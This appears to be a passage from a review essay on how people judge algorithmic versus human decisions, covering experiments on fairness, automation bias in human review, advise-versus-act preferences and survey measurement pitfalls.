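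Consistency affected fairness ratings far more than who had decided. Ratings fell by about 1.4 points when a division followed no single principle of fairness, such as splitting everything equally or letting people keep what they had worked for. The algorithm made 13% of its decisions this way, compared with 3% for humans, because it dealt with each type of token separately. Participants objected equally to inconsistency from humans and from the algorithm, unlike the forecasters who lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it err but forgave their own errors.

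Participants may have been choosing the views of several hundred people over those of one stranger, rather than a machine over a person. Chugunova and Luhan found that participants who disliked risk were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm, which suggests that participants were not just avoiding an eccentric individual. They may still have thought a majority was more likely to be fair. They might also have liked a person who consulted the survey before deciding, but the researchers deliberately left out that option.

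### Working for an algorithm

Researchers have also studied decision subjects by hiring them. A field experiment on MTurk began in February 2023, and 1,502 American workers completed it. Workers could ask to rate comments for $3 instead of sorting texts for $1. A few days later, they learned that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had judged them suitable or unsuitable for the better-paid job. The researchers had actually assigned the outcomes at random, and everyone did the same work.

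Four to seven days after the job, what looked like a different employer asked workers whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. Workers assigned to their job by the algorithm gave much the same answers as those assigned by a person, whether or not they had got the job they wanted. Of those assigned by the algorithm, 73% correctly remembered that it had made the decision.

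Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. There was weaker evidence that they also made more mistakes. An employer who asked only for their views on public policy would have missed these effects.

Some workers complained that an algorithm couldn't know them personally, and others that the member of staff didn't know them either. People therefore fear being treated as just another case by humans as well as by machines, and a human who knows no more about the applicant than the algorithm does may not relieve that fear.

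Reading about AI changed workers' policy views more than working for it did. Each worker rated comments about AI's benefits, its risks or, for comparison, fashion. Those who read about the benefits became somewhat more supportive of algorithms in government, including those who had been sceptical at first. For instance, they were 12 points more likely than the comparison group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who read about the risks were eight points less likely to support it. Views on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. The questions were about replacing officials, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same information would affect support for advisory tools.

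### Consulting, drafting and acting

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, compared an AI that advises with one that acts, using the same people and tasks. In the study, 121 adults in the United States and Britain read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. They then considered six new tasks, including handling a conflict with someone close to them, screening job candidates and giving money to charity. For each task, they said which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They could also reject all three.

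Participants rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about consulting them and 38% of choices about letting them act. The tasks were the same, so the difference is good evidence that people are warier of an AI that acts than of one that advises. Participants rejected 27% of offers to draft a message that they could edit before sending. However, the drafts were all replies to friends who wanted advice, so this rate may be lower than 38% because the task was easier as well as because participants could edit the message.

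Participants were willing to let an AI act for them in 62% of choices. That share is surprisingly high, but the AI didn't actually send any messages or turn down any candidates. Participants had also just spent eight rounds choosing between the advisers with no option to refuse, which may have made using one feel normal. They rejected AI action almost as often in personal matters (37%) as in tasks that affected other people (40%), so they don't seem to have been much more cautious for job candidates than for themselves.

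People may also want different things from an adviser and an agent. Park and colleagues found that when participants were only reading advice, they most liked an adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values would normally favour. This preference disappeared when they considered giving the advisers new tasks. An adviser that disagrees with you can be useful if you are free to ignore it, but few people would want an agent to act against their wishes.

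### Does the reviewer catch the mistakes?

A human check improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than he introduces. Suppose a bank's software gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects four of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules five of its correct decisions. The four people he helped would be grateful, but the bank would get 89 cases right instead of 90.

Something similar happened in Zurich, where predictions that participants could change ended up wrong by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those they had to submit unchanged. The difference is small, but participants felt more confident about their final predictions when they could change them. They changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't approving everything without thinking.

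Sele and Chugunova report that participants were less likely to change the worst predictions. They changed 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and the changes they made to the very wrong ones were smaller. Participants had little chance of doing better, because they had the same nine facts as the model, and a large error usually meant that a pupil had done much better or worse than those facts suggested. A teacher who knew the pupil might have spotted the problem. The experiment shows that reviewers with no extra information, who may include many loan officers, are poor at catching a model's large errors, but it doesn't show that all reviewers are.

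Participants also showed a mild sign of automation bias. When they changed a prediction, they changed it by about 0.9 percentiles less if it came from the model than if it came from the other person, even though the two sets of predictions were almost identical.

### Seeing the computer's answer first

A mistake by the software may change how a reviewer sees the evidence, which is worse than the reviewer overlooking the mistake. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases but was the opposite of what they suggested in the third.

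Half the participants saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it. The table shows how many were right.

| | AI's assessment first | Own judgement first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own judgement, in the case the AI got wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgement, in both cases the AI got right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
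| Confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

Seeing a wrong AI assessment first greatly reduced the share of people who judged the case correctly. Seeing correct assessments raised it by about as much, but this benefit did not reappear in a second experiment. When the AI was wrong, people who judged the case before seeing its assessment did not reach significantly better final verdicts than people who saw the assessment first. Of those who judged first, 66% were right on their own, but only 43% were right after seeing the AI's mistake.

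Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong assessment, while 58 corrected it fully. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option, so the AI's mistake mostly made people unsure. A defendant whom the witnesses had cleared is better off with an unsure judge than with one who follows the AI, but worse off than with one who never saw its assessment.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses suggested innocence, the average rating was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's wrong assessment and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses suggested guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The AI's mistakes moved people by about ten points even in cases they could easily have judged alone, but on average didn't reverse their opinion.

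In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's assessment before judging were no more accurate overall than the AI alone, which was right in two cases out of three. Of these 76 people, 28 were right in the case the AI got wrong, and 48 were right in both of the cases it got right. Even if everyone else was right in one of those two cases, the group made 152 correct judgements out of 228, which is also two-thirds. The human check therefore corrected some mistakes but introduced at least as many. This comparison is harsh because it counts "medium" as wrong. Agudo and colleagues also chose how often the AI would be right and did not set out to compare it with people.

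### Trained reviewers and real officials

The participants in these experiments were not professionals, and training might make people better at checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

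In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Members of the public changed their answers about as often when the advice came from a human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

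Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, even if that answer was already correct. The total of 1,592 trials for the public is about the number expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed with the participant.

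Users can also make mistakes by failing to act when a system gives no warning. For example, a doctor who relies on software to flag dangerous prescriptions could miss one that the software doesn't flag. The aircraft experiment could not measure this kind of mistake because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

Evidence from real workplaces suggests that officials may correct software less often than experimental participants do. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk reoffended. As with the loan officer who changes few recommendations, the low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the officials are careless. But they need a second person's approval only when they change a rating, so agreeing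 is the easiest way to get through their files.

### Would people still want the check?

The Zurich participants wanted humans to monitor algorithms, even though their own changes had made the predictions less accurate. They received no feedback during the task, so they could not have known this. Sele and Chugunova leave open whether people are unaware of the loss of accuracy or willing to accept it.

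No participants in these experiments were told how well human reviewers perform and then asked whether they still wanted one, so the question remains open. The court experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues came close. Their participants knew that the judge had barely looked at the recommendation and were satisfied anyway, but they didn't learn whether such a review improved the decisions. The MTurk workers did change their views when given information about AI, though hardly at all on parole, where people may care most about a human check.

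Whether people would still want a human check that made decisions less accurate probably depends on why they want it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants liked a decision with high human involvement largely because they expected it to be accurate, so evidence that it wasn't might change their minds. Evidence of inaccuracy would matter less to someone who wants an official to explain a refusal. The size of the loss in accuracy should matter too. In Zurich, the human check increased the average error by only about 3%, which many people might accept for a decision about their own lives.

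People may also respond to such evidence by asking to improve the human check rather than drop it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, which would cost more than having one official click "confirm".

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on the person using the system and too little on whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Letting that person question the decision could make the human check more accurate as well as fairer. The Zurich participants struggled because they had no information that the model lacked. If a loan applicant tells the officer that she has started a better-paid job since the bank collected its data, he learns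 something that isn't in her file and has a reason to overrule the software.

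## How far can the measurements be trusted?

In both the Zurich forecasting experiment and the token-division experiment, participants' choices favoured algorithms more than their stated opinions did. Researchers who used only one of these measures would have drawn a different conclusion about what participants thought. The table compares six common methods.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
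|---|---|---|
| Poll question | How many people choose each answer, if the sample is good | Why they chose it, or what arrangement they pictured |
| Vignette rating | Whether changing one detail, such as the human's role, changes the average rating | How much people would give up to get the version they prefer |
| Conjoint choice | How much weight people give each feature, within the range on offer | The weight of features the researchers left out |
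| Incentivised choice | What people choose when their own money depends on it | What they would choose with a mortgage or a prison sentence at stake |
| Stated tolerable error rate | The standard people would like a system to meet | The error rate at which they would refuse to use it |
| Citizens' jury | What a small group concludes after hearing evidence | What the wider public thinks, or what other witnesses might have led the jurors to conclude |

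A question can also measure something other than what its label suggests. Kern and colleagues' respondents rated fairness and acceptability almost identically, and Bansak and Paulson's respondents said they cared more about racial equality than their choices showed. In the nine-country military survey, the items differed both in how much the AI did and in the task.

Most vignettes also give respondents nothing to gain or lose. *When AI is Fairer Than Humans* reports three experiments in which 1,880 Americans rated a decision-maker as fairer when an unfair financial decision favoured them than when it favoured somebody else. This bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI. The gap in fairness ratings between humans and machines may therefore depend on whether respondents picture themselves winning or losing.

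People may not predict their own behaviour well either. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), one group said whether they would rather do certain tasks alone or with an AI model, and another group did tasks with AI available. People used AI more often than the stated preferences suggested. The count of AI use was generous, because using it once during a task was enough. The study also concerns help with one's own work, which people may see differently from an automated decision about a loan.

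### What the system is called

Pew asked about "AI", the Bertelsmann Stiftung asked about "algorithms" and "computers", and Dietvorst and colleagues told participants about a "sophisticated" statistical model. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the choice of name affects people's judgments. In one experiment, 622 people, mostly in the UK, read about a worker called Chris. A manager or a system either evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls or assigned him a machine part to check. The system always decided alone, and only its name varied. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7.

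| Decision-maker | Evaluation: fairness | Evaluation: trust | Assignment: fairness | Assignment: trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
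| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the task was to evaluate Chris, the manager scored 2.80 points higher for fairness than "artificial intelligence" but only 1.75 points higher than the "sophisticated statistical model". Changing the name reduced the gap by more than a third. "Algorithm" also scored significantly higher than "artificial intelligence", while "computer program" did not. The statistical model was the highest-rated system for evaluating Chris but the lowest-rated for assigning work, so researchers can't correct for a name by adding a fixed number of points.

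The task still affected fairness ratings more than what the system was called. People rated "artificial intelligence" 2.62 points fairer when it assigned Chris a job than when it evaluated him.

The experiment repeated part of an earlier one by Lee, who called the system an "algorithm" and found no significant difference between people's trust in it and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but found significantly less trust in it than in a manager with the other four names. They conclude that the choice of name could have determined whether their study supported Lee's. But one of those four names was "algorithm", the term Lee used, so something other than the name must explain why the two studies got different results for it. Only 40 to 48 people read each version, too few to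 show that people trusted a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence" to assign work.

In the other experiment, 397 people said whether a system or a human would be better at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system had one of ten names, which made no significant difference to their answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who compare a machine directly with a human may think of it only as "not a human". These participants also rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable in general than a "sophisticated statistical model" (4.01 against 3.44 out of 5), although people in the experiment about Chris trusted artificial intelligence less than the statistical model to evaluate him.

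### Which question comes first

People's judgments of AI and human decision-makers can depend on which they are asked about first. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents said how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI made the decision and if human recruiters did, with the two questions in random order. People who answered about AI first were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters. People who answered about humans first were less worried about discrimination by AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*.

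Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, argues that the possibility of using AI makes people notice the shortcomings of human decisions. A simpler explanation may be that people were more worried about AI to begin with and tried to keep their two answers similar. Answering about AI first would then raise their worry about recruiters, and answering about recruiters first would lower their worry about AI.

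On either explanation, human recruiters will look worse in a survey where the AI questions always come first than in one that starts with humans. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only each person's first answer. Pew's healthcare poll presented its three arrangements side by side, which encourages respondents to compare them. A patient who meets only one arrangement may never make that comparison. The Exeter survey didn't include AI that advises a recruiter, so it can't show whether thinking about automated decisions makes people view advisory tools more favorably.

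### General scales of attitudes to AI

Psychologists often measure an attitude with a scale, a set of statements that people rate. The ratings are combined into one or more scores. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of scales for attitudes to AI. The scales had 4 to 44 statements and measured one to six aspects of attitude. Many separated positive from negative views, and some separated thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Olpak warns that two scales with the same label may measure different things.

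Several widely used scales don't give separate scores for AI that decides and AI that advises. The four statements in the AI Attitude Scale are that AI will improve the respondent's life, that it will improve their work, that they will use it, and that it is positive for humanity (*The efficiency-gain illusion*). The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has 20 statements and gives one score for benefits and another for concerns. One of its statements is "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people" (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025, *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*). *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) criticises this scale as too general to measure attitudes even to a single type of AI.

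Researchers sometimes want a general measure. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, designed a 12-statement scale that was not tied to any particular use of AI, and found that more agreeable people viewed AI more favourably. But a high score on such a scale wouldn't show that someone accepts automated decisions. Polish respondents to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's poll, for example, liked algorithms but often wanted to ban fully automated decisions.

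One published scale does separate advising from deciding. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) asked 891 Germans in 2019 how threatening they found AI in each of four functions. Each person answered about either loans, hiring or medicine. Each function had three items that differed in wording, such as AI that will "recommend", "propose" or "suggest" a treatment. The table gives the average of the three items, from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening).

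| What the AI does | Loans | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognises, e.g. detects a disease | 3.09 | 3.17 | 1.92 |
| Predicts, e.g. forecasts how it will develop | 2.77 | 3.69 | 2.27 |
| Recommends an action | 3.10 | 3.24 | 2.35 |
| Decides on an action | 4.03 | 4.34 | 3.83 |
| Gap between deciding and recommending | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.48 |

In every field, people found AI most threatening when it made the decision, and the difference between deciding and the other functions was largest in medicine. People saw little threat in AI that recommends a treatment, but AI that decides on one seemed almost as threatening as AI that decides on a loan. A single score for medical AI would have hidden this difference. But perceived threat didn't always rise with the degree of automation. In hiring, people found AI that predicts more threatening than AI that recommends, perhaps because they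 disliked the idea of a computer forecasting their performance.

Respondents rated all four functions together, which may have encouraged them to distinguish between the functions. They didn't learn how accurate the AI was or whether anyone could overrule its decisions. The sample was also highly educated, since 82% had Germany's highest school-leaving certificate.

### What respondents have to imagine

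When a study doesn't state how accurate a system is, people rely on their own beliefs about its accuracy, which don't always favour the human. *OK Computer* measured how much workers on an online platform would pay for a human or an algorithm to evaluate them. The workers thought human recruiters made more errors, although the human and the algorithm received the same information. In the robot court experiments, by contrast, people expected the algorithm to be right less often than a human. Leaving accuracy out can therefore exaggerate a preference for humans in one setting and hide it in another.

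The term "human review" is also vague. Someone who asks for it may picture a reviewer who would notice and overrule a biased system. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that favoured applicants of certain races. In an experiment of this kind described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often without AI, but followed the preferences of severely biased AI about 90% of the time. Because the applicants were equally qualified, following the AI was not an obvious mistake in any single case, and a reviewer would have had to look across many cases to notice the bias.

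HRD also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, but this figure doesn't show how much the reviewers change. Pollsters could get clearer answers by telling respondents how long the reviewer has, what she can see and how often she changes the result. They could also ask respondents what kind of review they had in mind.

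### Separating assumed accuracy from the human's role

Suppose researchers want to know how much of the resistance to automated decisions comes from a belief that such decisions are less accurate. They could randomly divide 1,600 people into four equal groups, each reading a different story about a bank's lending software. In two stories the software advises a loan officer, and in two it decides alone. One story of each type doesn't mention accuracy. The other says that for every 1,000 applicants, the final decisions wrongly refuse 80 reliable borrowers and approve 30 people who will default. The table shows invented average ratings, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

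| Accuracy | Software advises | Software decides | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unstated | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Stated, and the same for both | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

The gap is 1.4 points when people have to guess how accurate each arrangement is, and 0.9 points when they read that both are equally accurate. Assumed accuracy therefore accounts for 0.5 points, or about 36% of the gap.

The stated figures have to describe the final decisions. If respondents learned only that the software was 89% accurate, they could still expect the officer to correct some of its mistakes, and the remainder would include that expected improvement.

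With real data, a remainder of 0.9 would be good evidence that people still prefer an officer after being told the two arrangements are equally accurate. It wouldn't prove that they object to automation in principle. Some might not believe the accuracy figures, which the researchers could check by asking how many mistakes they expected from each arrangement. Others might want an explanation or someone to complain to, and might accept an automated decision if the bank provided these in another way.

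The remainder also doesn't show how many people object. The average gap would be 0.9 points if 15% of people rated the automated decision six points lower and everyone else rated the two arrangements equally, or if nearly everyone rated the automated decision about a point lower. A bank could satisfy the first population by letting a minority ask for an officer, but this might do little for the second.

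The 0.5-point estimate applies only to the accuracy the researchers chose, since people might mind automation less if the bank made 10 mistakes per 1,000 applicants instead of 110. Stating the figures may also draw attention to mistakes that respondents hadn't considered, which could affect one arrangement more than the other. The estimate is also less precise than either gap, because chance variation in all four groups affects it. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 100 people per group, it would run from about −0.1 to 1.1, so assumed accuracy might make no difference.

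Several experiments have used part of this design. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not state accuracy, Bansak and Paulson did not include an advisory version, and Horvath and colleagues stated the algorithm's accuracy but not the accuracy of the final decisions.

### Who answers, and when

Researchers select people at random from the population for a probability sample, such as the German Internet Panel, whereas people volunteer for an opt-in sample, such as one from MTurk or Prolific. Arees and colleagues also used an opt-in sample in their Spanish study, finding 644 participants through social networks and asking them to pass the link on. About 65% had a university education, and a fifth had a connection to computing through work or studies. Pollsters can adjust an opt-in sample to match the population's age and education, but they can't adjust for every reason people volunteered.

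Opt-in samples are a bigger problem for estimating percentages than for experiments, because random assignment keeps the experimental groups comparable with each other even if they don't resemble the population. The size of an effect may still differ in the population, for example if volunteers are more comfortable with computers and mind automation less than other people. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, though, people who owned many digital devices were no keener on automation than those who owned fewer.

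Attitudes can also change as AI improves and people use it more. Langer and colleagues ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT. Their participants rated the familiarity of "artificial intelligence" at 2.98 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for "computer program". People who now use a chatbot every day probably picture something different when they read "AI", so the ranking of the names may have changed.

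It is hard to predict which findings will last. Americans' discomfort with AI in their own healthcare held steady between 2022 and 2026, but the protection that doctors got from following AI advice seemed to shrink between 2020 and 2023. Experiments that tell people how accurate a system is should stay reliable longer than those that leave them to guess, because the answers depend less on what respondents think of current AI. Even then, people may more readily believe now than in 2018 that software diagnoses 95% of patients correctly.
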